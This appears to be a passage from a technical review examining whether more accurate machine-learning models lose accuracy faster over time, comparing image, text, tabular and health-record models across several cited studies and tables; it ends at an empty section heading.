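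The strongest inverse relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on images comes from Waterbirds, an artificial dataset in which a cue's meaning reverses. Of the image datasets, only the yearbook portraits change over time. Teney and colleagues found that models with better in-distribution accuracy were mostly also more accurate on later portraits, but there was a small trade-off among the best models. They consider the trade-off important because developers choose between the best models.

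Some of that trade-off may be chance. For each training run, Teney and colleagues marked the pass with the highest in-distribution accuracy and the pass with the highest later accuracy. This selection guarantees that the second pass has later accuracy at least as high as the first, and in-distribution accuracy no higher. The two passes would therefore look like a trade-off even if both accuracies fluctuated at random around a plateau. It would be better to choose the passes using one half of each test set and compare them on the other half.

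In Wild-Time, Yao and colleagues compared 13 training methods on the same portraits and on satellite images, using one architecture for each dataset. Several of the methods are meant to produce features that last. The researchers treated overlapping windows of years as the environments these methods need. The table shows accuracy after the cutoff for six of the 13 methods.

| Training method | Portraits from 1970 | Satellite images, 2016–2017 |
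|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.5% | 54.1% |
| Averaging the weights reached during training | 84.3% | 54.1% |
| Selective mixing of training examples (LISA) | 83.7% | 52.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 80.5% | 45.0% |
| Aligning features between periods (CORAL) | 77.5% | 49.4% |
| Updating the model one period at a time | 82.0% | 44.3% |

In Yao and colleagues' tests, no method was consistently better than ordinary training. Weight averaging did best on the portraits, almost five points ahead of ordinary training, but ordinary training's score had a standard deviation of 6.2 points across only three seeds. On the satellite images, the two methods designed to find relations that stay the same between periods scored about five and nine points below ordinary training.

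If the leading models lost accuracy because of unstable cues that training could easily avoid, these methods should have helped. Their failure to help is only weak evidence that such cues are unimportant, because some cues, like ties before 1970, may not have started to change in the training data.

### Can these tests detect unstable cues?

A positive correlation might mean that models rely little on unstable cues, or that the cues have not changed enough to reduce accuracy. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the second explanation fits most popular benchmarks. They derive the conditions under which a change in the data exposes a model's reliance on unstable cues, and show that the positive correlation disappears under those conditions. Most of the datasets they examined still had the correlation,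 so they consider them unsuitable for testing robustness to such cues.

In the two-feature example, the classifier that used both features would score higher on a benchmark where the sharp feature kept half its strength. That result would not show that the ranking would reverse if the sharp feature vanished.

The objection matters less for choosing a model when the test images really are newer. Such a test measures the drift that occurred, including any change in the unstable cues. The satellite results correctly show which models were better from 2016 to 2018, even if those years were a poor test of dependence on fragile features. That ranking might not hold after a larger change. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that abruptly alter a cue. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen also criticises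 the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use.

### Groups of images on which the leaders do worse

An average can also hide a reversal that affects only some of the images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such images in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, using a three-step method called OODSelect.

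1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models, and record each one's in-distribution accuracy and which of the changed test images it classifies correctly.
2. Search for a subset of a chosen size on which in-distribution accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with accuracy on the subset.
3. Check the correlation with models that played no part in the search.

Without the third step, a search over so many images could find a pattern that applied only to the models at hand. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so the method finds something other than difficult images.

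The next table gives the largest subset in which the correlation was about −0.3 or lower.

| Images | What changes | Size of the subset | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | hospital system | 55,000 | 77% |
| Tissue samples, hospital 5 | hospital | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects from several collections (VLCS) | collection | 800 | 30% |
| Wildlife (Terra Incognita) | camera location | 1,500 | 25% |
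| Objects in several styles (PACS) | photographs and art to sketches | 250 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole test set and −0.60 within the subset. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that the positive correlation can result from averaging over different kinds of images. In the wildlife data, the subset included animals that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared. The remaining images were more like the training data, with animals in daylight and in the centre of the frame.

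A correlation gives the direction of a difference but not its size. For example, suppose model A starts at 80% accuracy and model B at 90%. On 77% of the changed images, A scores 70% and B 69%. On the other 23%, A scores 50% and B 80%. B is behind on more than three-quarters of the images but ahead overall, by 71.5% to 65.4%. B is the better choice for someone who needs the best average, while a hospital whose patients' images mostly resemble the first group has a small reason to choose A.

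None of these changes is temporal, but the result matters for drift because the mix of images can change over time. In the invented example, the first group would have to grow from 77% to about 97% of the images before A caught up with B. If B were ten points behind on that group instead of one, A would match B at a 75% share. Running the search on later portraits or satellite images would show whether such groups exist there, and counting their share in each year would show whether they are growing.

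### Detectors of AI-generated images

The trade-off is most plausible for detectors that distinguish photographs from AI-generated images. The generators available when developers train a detector may leave artefacts, such as faint regular patterns from enlarging a small grid of numbers into a full picture. Such a pattern is localised and can separate the two types of image very well, but a new generator that builds images differently may not produce it. This change would arrive all at once with a new release, whereas hairstyles changed over years.

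Suppose detector A recognises 99% of photographs and 99% of generated images, while detector B uses cruder evidence and recognises 80% of each. On equal numbers of both kinds, A is 99% accurate and B is 80% accurate. If the generated images then come from a new generator, A might catch only 10% of them and B 60%. The photographs have not changed, so overall accuracy falls to 54.5% for A and 70% for B. A has lost 44.5 points and B has lost 10, which makes B the more accurate detector.

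B overtakes A only because its evidence lasts longer. If B also relied on artefacts of the old generators and caught only 10% of the new images, it would score 45% and remain behind A.

A direct test would order generators by release date, train several detectors on images from the earlier ones, and measure each detector on every later generator. It would need the same photographs throughout, so that any drop in performance came from the generated images. The comparison should use the area under the ROC curve as well as accuracy, and include a detector trained on each new generator to separate the effect of a detector's age from the difficulty of the images.

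## Whether accurate text and tabular models stay ahead

The image classifiers that were most accurate on data from the training period mostly stayed ahead on later data, even where they lost more accuracy than their rivals. Text and tables can change in other ways, as when new words and names appear or a salary that used to be high becomes ordinary. Some of the most accurate tabular methods also work by looking up old cases, which may no longer help predict new ones.

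### Text classifiers over 6 to 19 years

Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022), in *Building for Tomorrow*, followed many kinds of text classifier through three collections of dated text.

| | Tweets on gender equality | Tweets on any topic | Amazon book reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 2014 to 2019 | 2013 to 2020 | 2000 to 2018 |
| Prediction | support or opposition | positive or negative | five stars or one star |
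| Source of the labels | hashtags | emojis | the reviewer's rating |
| Texts per year | 48,000 | 99,800 | 26,200 |

Within each collection, every year has the same number of texts and the same proportions of the two classes, so neither label shift nor the amount of training data can explain a difference between years. Alkhalifa and colleagues trained each model on a single year and tested it on every year, giving 361 combinations for the book reviews, and averaged the scores by the gap between training year and test year. Equal training sets avoid the main flaw in Holzinger and Colletti's averages, where models with early cutoffs had less data. The averages still have a weakness because each gap covers different years. The 18-year gap in the book reviews includes only models trained on 2000 and tested on 2018.

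Each model combined a word representation, which turns words into numbers, with a classifier. Three of the representations (Word2Vec, fastText and GloVe) were static, so a word always gets the same list of numbers. The other three (BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2) were contextual, so a word's numbers also depend on the words around it. The classifiers included three simple methods, such as logistic regression, and three neural networks. The measure was the F1 score, averaged over the two classes.

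Losses varied much more between collections than between models. BERT, the best representation on the gender-equality tweets, scored more than 10% lower on tweets from five years after the training year. Losses were modest on the general tweets, and scores on the book reviews stayed level or rose a little in later years.

The combination that did best within the training year usually did best at other gaps too. Contextual representations beat static ones throughout and lost less performance, particularly on texts older than the training year. The best classifier overall was a recurrent network with an attention mechanism, and its performance fell about as much as the others'. Alkhalifa and colleagues therefore advise developers who have labels from only one year to choose the model that scores best on that year. Holzinger and Colletti draw nearly the opposite practical conclusion.

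The advice rests on a tendency, not a rule. Alkhalifa and colleagues present most of the scores as curves, did not tune the models extensively, and studied only tasks with two classes. Models with similar scores could have ranked in a different order without changing the overall pattern.

### Why the tweets aged faster than the book reviews

The vocabulary of the tweets changed much faster than that of the book reviews. In both Twitter collections, about 60% of the different words used in a year appeared only in that year. The book reviews had few new or disappearing words, and their total vocabulary shrank over time.

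Alkhalifa and colleagues looked for a way to predict a model's losses from unlabelled text. Their most consistent measure was the familiarity score:

- familiarity = words found in both the training and test texts ÷ words found only in the test texts

If the test texts contain 10,000 different words and 8,000 of them also occur in the training texts, the familiarity score is 8,000/2,000, or 4. If only 5,000 do, it is 1. The correlation between familiarity and F1 was 0.54 for the gender-equality tweets, 0.49 for the general tweets and 0.58 for the book reviews, so familiarity accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of the variation in F1. A developer can compute it before anyone has labelled the new texts and use it as a rough warning sign.

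Shared words can also change their meaning, which counting words would miss. Alkhalifa and colleagues trained a separate language model on each year's text and compared how the models represented the same short phrase. For a phrase praising Donald Trump's Twitter account, the similarity to the first year's representation fell from 0.85 in 2014 to 0.52 in 2020, where 1 would mean no change.

Familiarity may also explain why older models did so well on new book reviews. Reviewers in 2000 used a wider vocabulary than those in 2018, so the training data for a model built on reviews from 2000 already included most of the words in later reviews. There were many more unknown words when a model trained on 2018 reviews was tested on reviews from 2000. The later reviews may simply have been easier to classify, in which case a model's score could stay level even though the model was out of date.

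### Tasks whose answers do not depend on the date

Agarwal and Nenkova separate these two possibilities by measuring both deterioration and the gain from retraining. They chose four tasks in which the right answer does not depend on when someone asks. Whether a given review is negative, for example, does not change over time, unlike the name of a company's chief executive. This rules out the most direct kind of drift, in which the correct label for the same input changes, and leaves changes in what people write about and how they write it.

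Two of the tasks, finding names in tweets and recognising negative product reviews, appeared in the earlier comparison of old and newer models. The other two use *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2004. One is restoring capital letters to all-lower-case text, and the other is assigning an article to one of eight subject areas, such as sports or business. Agarwal and Nenkova divided the articles into six three-year blocks with the same amount of text in each. They trained a model on each block except the last and tested each model on all later blocks.

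The next table compares GloVe and RoBERTa, the least and most accurate of the four pretrained representations in the study. The change is the difference between the oldest model's scores on its first and last tests. The gain from retraining is the difference between the oldest and newest models' scores on the last test. All figures are in F1 points.

| Task | Change, GloVe | Change, RoBERTa | Gain from retraining, GloVe | Gain from retraining, RoBERTa |
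|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in tweets | −1.1 | +10.3 | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| Negative product reviews | −2.1 | +4.0 | 21.9 | 5.0 |
| Capital letters | −0.8 | −3.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Newspaper subjects | −4.6 | −6.0 | 9.7 | 8.4 |

The results for deterioration are mixed. RoBERTa improved on the first two tasks while GloVe slipped, but RoBERTa lost more points than GloVe on the two newspaper tasks, as premise 3 predicts. When decay is measured by the gain from retraining, RoBERTa does better on every task. For example, with capital letters, RoBERTa fell from 97.5 to 94.4, but a RoBERTa model trained 12 years later reached only 95.6 on the same articles. So about 1.2 of the 3.1 points lost are due to the model's age, and the rest to harder text.

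BERT and a fourth representation, ELMo, fell between GloVe and RoBERTa in accuracy, and on each task the four kept their initial ranking to the end. Their ageing followed accuracy less closely. On newspaper subjects, BERT and ELMo each gained about 12 points from retraining, more than the less accurate GloVe did. The models that began with random word vectors had the lowest scores on all four tasks, yet they lost 11.7 points on both names and newspaper subjects, and no version of the trade-off would predict that the weakest models would lose most.

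Models can decay on a task even when its correct answers stay the same. All four pretrained representations deteriorated significantly at classifying newspaper articles by subject. This is probably because news stories mention many new people, companies and events, so a model that had linked particular names with sport or business had fewer useful clues. In the capital-letters task, much of the evidence is in grammar and common words, which change slowly.

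Agarwal and Nenkova did not test models on the period they were trained on, because they had only 2,000 labelled tweets per year. The first two columns of figures therefore omit any drop in performance between the training period and the first test. That could matter for a model that loses most of its lead straight after the cutoff.

### Hate speech and other contrary cases

Events influence hate speech more than they do book reviews, and here a more capable model did prove sensitive to time. In *Time of Your Hate*, Florio, Basile and colleagues (2020) compared AlBERTo, an Italian language model, with a traditional classifier, varying the time between the training data and the test period. AlBERTo's performance depended strongly on this gap. With a suitable window of training data, however, its performance improved, and it needed fewer labelled examples than the traditional classifier.

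The result fits premise 3 better than Alkhalifa and colleagues' results do. It supports premise 4 less, because a model can be sensitive to the age of its training data and still be the best choice when that data is recent. For a platform that keeps labelling new posts, Florio and colleagues' findings support using AlBERTo and retraining it often.

Teney and colleagues found the clear trade-off on arXiv abstracts by comparing training methods, runs and stopping points, so the rankings between kinds of model could still be stable. A developer could be right to choose a contextual model over a static one and still stop training it at the wrong time.

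### Tabular models and splits by time

Many comparisons of tabular methods could not have detected decay. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks and judged that 53 might contain drift. Only 15 had the dates needed to train on earlier rows and test on later ones, and researchers had usually split the rows at random.

Their own benchmark has eight datasets from industry, on subjects such as loan defaults, grocery deliveries and weather, all split by time. Three families of method matter most for the argument:

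- **Boosted decision trees**, such as XGBoost and CatBoost, add up many small trees, each of which corrects errors left by those before it.
- **Multilayer perceptrons** here take a row's features as input instead of pixels. Some versions first expand each number into several learned ones.
- **Retrieval models**, such as TabR and ModernNCA, find the training rows most similar to a new row and predict from their labels.

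Retrieval models had beaten strong boosted trees by a sizeable margin on earlier benchmarks, but they fell behind a plain perceptron on TabReD. The average rank (lower is better) was 2.9 for XGBoost, 5.0 for the perceptron, and 5.6 and 6.0 for the retrieval models ModernNCA and TabR.

This looks like the rank reversal that Holzinger and Colletti warn of, but TabReD also has many more features than earlier benchmarks, some of them noisy or redundant. Those features could lead a search for similar rows to poor matches even without drift. To isolate the effect of time, Rubachev and colleagues ran four methods on the same eight datasets with both random and time-based splits of equal size. XGBoost's lead over the perceptrons shrank on six datasets when the test rows came from a later period. TabR beat the plain perceptron on cooking times and insurance offers with random splits, but was slightly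 behind on both in the main comparison, which used time-based splits.

However, random splits may exaggerate how much the leading models lose, as they may have done with portraits from the same yearbook. If a restaurant is short of staff one evening, every order that evening takes longer. A model good at spotting similar rows can exploit this when some of those orders are in the training set and others are in the test set. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that XGBoost may benefit from this kind of leakage.

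The ranks also make small differences look large. On the navigation dataset, TabR's error was only 1.4% higher than XGBoost's. Although XGBoost's lead shrank, XGBoost remained among the best methods on later data, as the convolutional networks did on the yearbook portraits.

### The value of the newest rows

The retrieval models did poorly partly because of how the benchmark used its most recent data. Rubachev and colleagues set aside the last stretch before the cutoff for validation, using it to choose each model's settings and decide when to stop training. The models therefore never trained on the rows closest to the test period, and the retrieval models could not look them up.

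Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, kept the test data fixed and changed only how the earlier data were divided. In one comparison, moving the training rows closer to the test period while keeping the same validation rows improved performance by an average of 1.62% across three methods, and by 2.19% for ModernNCA, the only retrieval model of the three.

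They then trained on the newest rows and validated on older ones. This works if the data drift at a fairly even rate, because a model that stays accurate on somewhat older data should also stay accurate on data that are newer by a similar amount. The change improved performance by an average of 2.18% across 11 methods. ModernNCA now ranked well ahead of the plain perceptron, though TabR remained slightly behind it.

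| Method | Average rank with the new split | Improvement over the original split |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 2.1 | 2.4% |
| XGBoost | 3.4 | 2.1% |
| TabM (many perceptrons combined) | 4.0 | 1.3% |
| ModernNCA | 4.9 | 2.5% |
| Plain perceptron | 8.0 | 3.5% |
| TabR | 8.1 | 2.2% |

The plain perceptron gained more from the new split than any of the methods at the top of the table. If accurate models depended most on fresh data, those methods should have gained most. The comparison is imperfect because the new split changes the validation data as well as the age of the training data, but it gives no sign that sensitivity to age rises with accuracy.

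Cai and Ye also found weekly and yearly cycles in the data. Customers may behave on a Saturday more as they did the previous Saturday than as they did on Friday. In such data, a feature can lose its predictive value for a few days and then regain it, so a model's age is a poor guide to its accuracy unless the test period covers whole cycles.

### Causal features and all features

Another way to look for the trade-off is to remove the features that seem least likely to last. Causes of an outcome should remain more reliable predictors than features that are only correlated with it when the data change, at least if the mechanism linking the causes to the outcome stays the same. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, benefits and politics.

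They used published research and expert advice to sort the features. For predicting diabetes, they counted education and former smoking among the causes. They put obesity in a wider group of arguable causes, because diabetes and its treatment can also affect weight, and classed high blood pressure as a likely effect of the disease. They then trained many kinds of model on each group and tested them in a new domain. The shifts are mostly between groups of people or places, not periods. In the diabetes task, for example, the domains are defined by race.

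Models with all the features were the most accurate, within the margin of error, on all 16 tasks in both the original and new domains. Their accuracy did not fall more than that of models restricted to causes, and on seven tasks it fell significantly less. Adding likely effects to the causes improved accuracy in the new domain on all five tasks where Nastl and Hardt identified such effects.

Some of the causal models were too weak for a small drop in accuracy to mean much. On seven tasks, they mostly predicted the more common class for everyone. To predict deaths in hospital, Nastl and Hardt kept only five causal features out of 7,491. This was the only task on which the causal models had the smaller drop, and that was because they always predicted the same outcome.

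Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, dispute what these results imply for causal theory. They examined three of the datasets on which the causal models had trailed the full models most. Many features labelled as causes were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most, while for many other features it hardly changed. Either the labels were wrong or unmeasured influences had disturbed the relation. The full models did better because their additional features were stable, which fits the condition derived earlier for a leading model to stay ahead.

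Machlanski and colleagues also built a case in which causes win. The outcome is the effect of one cause, plus s times the effect of several other features, plus noise. In training, s is 1. Suppose the other features are independent of the cause, and that both their combined effect in training and the noise have a variance of 1. The mean squared errors on later data are then:

- with all features: 1 + (1 − s)²
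- with the cause only: 1 + s²

| s on later data | Error with all features | Error with the cause only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| −1 (reversed) | 5.00 | 2.00 |

The other features must lose half their effect before the model does better without them. Machlanski and colleagues tested only s = 1 and s = −1, the mildest and harshest rows of the table.

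Nastl and Hardt offer a simple explanation for their result. If domains differ only in how often each kind of case occurs, the best possible classifier for one is also the best for the others, so a more accurate model should transfer well. The same reasoning applies over time to tasks whose correct answers don't change, if the training data cover the cases that become common later, but older newspaper articles don't cover people who first enter the news later.

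### Models that take the date into account

Recent methods for temporal tables try to adjust for drift instead of discarding features. Adding the date as another number did not help, and splitting it into year, month, day and so on made three neural methods slightly worse on average. Cai and Ye got better results by encoding the date as sine and cosine waves that repeat daily, weekly, monthly and yearly, plus an optional linear trend. This improved the plain perceptron by 1.31% but ModernNCA by only 0.30%.

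In their later paper on temporal modulation, Cai and Ye use the date to rescale each feature before the model sees it. The formula is:

- adjusted value = γ(t) × reshaped value + β(t)

Here γ and β depend on the date t and control the feature's scale and position. The reshaping step corrects a lopsided distribution. Suppose salaries averaged 40,000 in one year, with a standard deviation of 10,000, and 60,000 in a later year, with a standard deviation of 15,000. Without reshaping, γ could be 1/10,000 in the first year and 1/15,000 in the second, with β at −4 in both. A salary of 50,000 in the first year and one of 75,000 in the second would then both become 1, so a rule about high earners could stay the same even though the salary cut-off had risen.

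On TabReD, this adjustment improved TabM on seven of the eight datasets and gave it the best average rank of the 20 models compared, 3.5 against 4.4 for CatBoost. The adjusted TabM beat CatBoost on five datasets, tied on one and lost on two. Adjusting only the raw inputs of a plain perceptron achieved 87% of the improvement from adjusting every stage of the network. Much of the avoidable loss on these tables therefore seems to come from changes in what individual values mean, which a developer can correct without giving up a discriminative feature.

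The method must estimate γ and β for dates outside its training data. It can continue a trend or repeat a cycle, but it cannot predict a sudden change in tax law or a new pricing policy.

Looking up old rows is still a problem for the newest tabular systems. These tabular foundation models are networks that are pretrained on many tables and given labelled rows as context when they make a prediction. *TabDivER* (2026) reports that on TabReD, rows with similar features can have different labels because the relation between features and labels has changed over time. Choosing a more varied set of rows helped TabDPT, which otherwise uses the nearest ones. It worsened results for TabICL, which already draws a large random sample, and for LimiX, which has a better way of selecting relevant rows. A model that relies on a few close matches can be misled if those matches are old, and a broad sample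 reduces that risk.

### What the leader's advantage consists of

Retrieval models get part of their accuracy from particular past cases, which go out of date. Contextual language models are accurate largely because they make better use of the surrounding words, which can also help with words that were rare in their training data. This difference may explain why time-based splits hurt the leading retrieval models while RoBERTa kept its lead over GloVe for more than a decade. The trade-off should be most visible where success depends on names, events or individual records that are soon replaced, and where developers cannot retrain quickly.

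Three studies of Amazon reviews suggest that the exact task matters too. Holzinger and Colletti gave all five ratings equal weight, and their recurrent networks decayed faster than simpler ones. Agarwal and Nenkova had models predict only whether a review had more than three stars, and RoBERTa's score rose over time. Alkhalifa and colleagues kept only one-star and five-star book reviews, and the performance of old models did not decline.

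A model may need little more than words such as "waste" and "wonderful" to tell one-star reviews from five-star ones, and those words have kept their meaning. Telling three stars from four depends on faint praise and qualified complaints. Recurrent networks have an advantage there because they use word order, but the way people phrase such judgments may change sooner. The three studies also differ in years, products and models, so comparing them cannot settle the question. A better test would train the same recurrent and feed-forward networks on the same reviews, once with all five ratings and once with only the one-star and five-star reviews. If fine distinctions cause the recurrent networks' extra decay, most of it should disappear in the second version, along with most of their initial lead.

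## Whether frozen pretrained encoders decay more slowly

Holzinger and Colletti also conclude that frozen pretrained encoders are less accurate within the training period but have steadier accuracy later. They suggest that these encoders use coarser features that change less over time. They did not measure this, and their saliency maps cover only networks trained on the portraits.

On average, frozen pretrained encoders appear to decay more slowly. On the portraits, the nine frozen encoders lost between 7.9 and 10.4 points, while the convolutional and residual networks lost between 12.3 and 13.9. On the product reviews, the language encoder DeBERTa-v3 had the smallest rise in error of all 19 models, at 0.043.

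### Portraits

The encoders also had less accuracy to lose, starting between 65.8% and 79.8%, compared with 87.0% to 92.7% for the convolutional and residual networks. A fairer comparison accounts for starting accuracy, using the straight line that relates it to decay in the 12 networks trained on the portraits. Eight of the nine encoders lost 0.1 to 1.7 points more than that line predicts. The exception, ConvNeXt-S, lost 1.5 points less than predicted. It is a convolutional network pretrained on labelled photographs and was the most accurate of the nine.

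At the 1944 cutoff, the encoders lost 21.4 points on average, about five more than the convolutional and residual networks. The next table pairs three encoders with networks that started at about the same accuracy. CLIP-B32 learned from images and their captions, and EVA02-B learned by filling in hidden parts of images.

| Trained up to 1944 | Start | Future | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-S (frozen) | 96.3% | 78.5% | 17.8 |
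| CNN-L | 97.1% | 80.2% | 16.8 |
| CLIP-B32 (frozen) | 94.3% | 69.9% | 24.5 |
| CNN-S | 95.0% | 79.1% | 15.9 |
| EVA02-B (frozen) | 93.1% | 67.9% | 25.2 |
| MLP-M | 93.4% | 77.6% | 15.9 |

The frozen encoders CLIP-B32 and EVA02-B decayed faster than a small network with a similar starting accuracy, each losing about nine more points of accuracy.

This doesn't show in the overall averages because they weight the cutoffs unevenly and include some at which the encoders did badly even on portraits from their own period. With a cutoff of 1978, the encoders averaged only 66% on portraits from that year, compared with 82% for the convolutional networks, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The scores may be low because the portraits are only 32 pixels wide and such encoders usually learn from much larger pictures. Training also adjusted only a single linear layer, which had to suit every year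 from 1905 to the cutoff.

### Reviews and abstracts

DeBERTa-v3 is the best example of the proposed trade-off. With a cutoff in the first half of 2017, its starting error was 0.758, much higher than the 0.681 of the recurrent network BiLSTM-M. On later reviews it was slightly ahead, with an error of 0.814 against 0.828. But the small transformer TX-S stayed well ahead of both, with an error of 0.748 on later reviews. Over all cutoffs, DeBERTa-v3 lost only 3.6% of its advantage over always predicting three stars, compared with 6.1% for the steadiest feed-forward network, so its low starting accuracy doesn't explain its steadiness.

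The other six encoders did less well. Across all seven, error rose by an average of 0.075, only slightly less than the 0.080 for the feed-forward networks, which started with much lower errors. At the earliest cutoff, error rose more for the encoders (0.131) than for the feed-forward networks (0.117).

On the scientific abstracts, DeBERTa-v3 lost 6.5 points, more than any other model except ELECTRA, which lost 7.3. These two encoders had the lowest starting scores of all 20 models, at 92.6% and 91.7%. ModernBERT lost the least, 2.5 points, and started at 97.4%, about level with the networks trained on the abstracts. Among the encoders, lower starting scores went with larger losses, the opposite of what a trade-off between accuracy and stability would produce. DeBERTa-v3's results suggest that stability depends on the task as much as on the encoder.

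The trained text networks all use frozen RoBERTa as their encoder, so these experiments can compare the networks but can't show what pretraining itself does. A linear layer receives one vector summarizing each text, while the other networks start from a vector for each word.

| Added to frozen RoBERTa | Reviews, starting error | Reviews, rise | Abstracts, start | Abstracts, points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
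| Linear layer | 0.856 | 0.088 | 95.9% | 3.6 |
| FFN-S (feed-forward) | 0.766 | 0.075 | 97.3% | 3.4 |
| TX-S (transformer) | 0.686 | 0.090 | 98.0% | 2.9 |
| BiLSTM-M (recurrent) | 0.696 | 0.128 | 98.1% | 2.9 |

The linear layer is the least accurate at the start on both tasks, and it is not the most stable on either. Using a frozen encoder with as little extra training as possible did not make accuracy more stable here, except in comparison with the recurrent network on the reviews.

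### Encoders pretrained on data from the "future"

Pretraining dates make the comparison harder to interpret. RoBERTa's training text extends far into the abstracts' "future" periods, and Agarwal and Nenkova list news articles up to February 2019 among its training data. A model trained on abstracts up to 2000 is tested on 25 later years, 18 of which had ended by February 2019. The image encoders learned largely from photographs collected in the internet era, while most of the portraits' "future" periods are in the twentieth century.

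Later data can help even if they contain no labels for the task. *SkinAdvisor* (2026) describes a system that forecasts sales of skins, cosmetic outfits for video-game characters. The developers first pretrained its encoder on player-activity records that continued past each skin's launch. These records contained no sales figures, but they indirectly reflected the sales the system was supposed to predict, because a popular skin attracts more players and leads to more matches. The developers then limited pretraining to earlier seasons. They advise checking when the pretraining data end, because the usual checks on training and test data miss this kind of leak.

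*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) describes the same problem in causal terms. It calls text written after the forecast date but before the model's training cutoff "bridge data". Later events influence both this text and the outcome, so a model trained on the text can do better than any real forecaster could have. The paper distinguishes this leak from recency, the legitimate advantage a model has on questions close to the end of its training data.

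Pretraining on recent data can also lower scores on old data. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained language models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of the same web collection from different years. They then fine-tuned each model (continued training all its weights) on the same labelled data for five tasks. The models did worse on test data that were older or newer than their pretraining text, and substantial fine-tuning did not remove the loss. The effect was stronger at this size than in models with 20 million parameters, which somewhat supports the idea that more capable models are more sensitive to time.

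Late pretraining can therefore reduce measured decay both by lowering accuracy on earlier data and by raising it on later data. Suppose two encoders are given the same labelled data. The one pretrained up to 2005 scores 92% on papers from 2005 and 86% on later ones, while the one pretrained up to 2019 scores 90% and 88%. Decay is 6 points for the older encoder and 2 for the newer one. This makes the portrait results at the 1944 cutoff more surprising, because the encoders lost more accuracy despite having learned from modern photographs.

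Agarwal and Nenkova doubt that pretraining dates matter much. GloVe and ELMo, two of their word representations, predate the product reviews from 2016 to 2018, yet models built on them did at least as well on those reviews as on earlier ones. BERT's and RoBERTa's pretraining text covers the whole period of the newspaper articles, but those models still deteriorated. This evidence is limited because the later reviews may have been easier to classify, and because pretraining on text from the same period as the articles could reduce deterioration without preventing it. Longpre and colleagues changed the pretraining date while keeping the model and task the same, so their result is stronger evidence that dates matter. Agarwal and Nenkova recommend this kind of experiment.

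### What a fair test requires

A fair test needs an encoder whose pretraining data ends no later than the labelled training data. *Time Machine GPT* (2024) pretrains a series of language models from scratch under strict date limits, because an existing model trained further on old text has already learned from later data. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several other series, including ChronoBERT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024.

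ChronoBERT's years nearly match those of the scientific abstracts. Researchers could train three models on the labelled abstracts up to 2010 and test them on the same later papers:

- a linear layer on the encoder pretrained up to 2010
- a linear layer on the encoder pretrained up to 2024
- a network trained from scratch on the abstracts

Comparing the two encoders would show how much the later pretraining text helps. Comparing the 2010 encoder with the network trained from scratch would show whether pretraining itself slows decay. For the reasons given earlier, the experiment should also include fresh versions of each model.

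An easier check is to split the test period at the date when pretraining ended. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) does this for two language models whose training data ended in June 2024, using the same prompts and data series in both periods. It also tests two forecasting models whose pretraining data could not have included test data from either period. The forecasting models' results differed by less than 2% between the periods, which suggests that the later period was not simply harder. Holzinger and Colletti's published matrices would allow a similar check on abstracts from before and after 2019.

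Image encoders are harder to test this way, especially on the portraits, because a fair encoder for the 1944 cutoff could use only photographs taken by then. More recent images are easier to date. In *TiC-CLIP*, Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) assembled 12.7 billion image-text pairs from 2014 to 2022 and found that OpenAI's CLIP, trained on data up to 2020, was about 8% less accurate than more recently trained models at matching images and text from 2021 and 2022. An encoder can therefore go out of date even without a trained layer on top of it.

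### Health records with a common cutoff

*EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (Guo, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023) comes close to a fair test, using hospital records from Stanford. The researchers pretrained an encoder on patients' records from 2009 to 2012 to predict the next day's medical codes, such as diagnoses, drugs and procedures. They then froze it and trained a logistic regression on its output, using admissions from the same years. The comparison model was a logistic regression on simple indicators of which codes had appeared in a patient's record and when. They tested both models on admissions from 2013 to 2021.

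The encoder model had a higher AUC than the comparison model within the training period and afterwards on three of the four tasks. The table shows how much AUC fell where the two models decayed differently.

| Outcome | Fall, simple indicators | Fall, frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Stay of seven days or more, average over later periods | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Transfer to intensive care, 2017–2021 | 8.0% | 3.3% |
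| Readmission within 30 days, 2017–2021 | 4.4% | 7.3% |

For long stays and intensive care, the encoder model was more accurate at first and decayed more slowly. It decayed faster on readmission, the only task on which it was not more accurate. Guo and colleagues suggest that the encoder learns how medical codes relate to each other, which gives a description of the patient that stays useful for longer than the separate codes do.

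Some of the encoder's advantage may come from how the researchers prepared its input. They added broader categories to each code, so that a specific ear diagnosis also counted as an ear disorder. In the Boston intensive-care study, grouping related measurements had made models much more stable without any pretraining. But Guo and colleagues also trained networks of the same architecture directly on each task, and the frozen encoder discriminated between outcomes at least as well, which is evidence that pretraining itself helped.

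A second experiment used up to 1.8 million patients for pretraining, and performance on later admissions improved as the number grew. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the larger sets also contained more recent records, so recency may explain some of the improvement, a problem the main comparison avoids. The encoder's higher starting accuracy may not hold in other comparisons. *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (2025) tested the same kind of encoder in a later benchmark and found that models based on counts of medical codes remained competitive.

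### Photographs from 2007 to 2020

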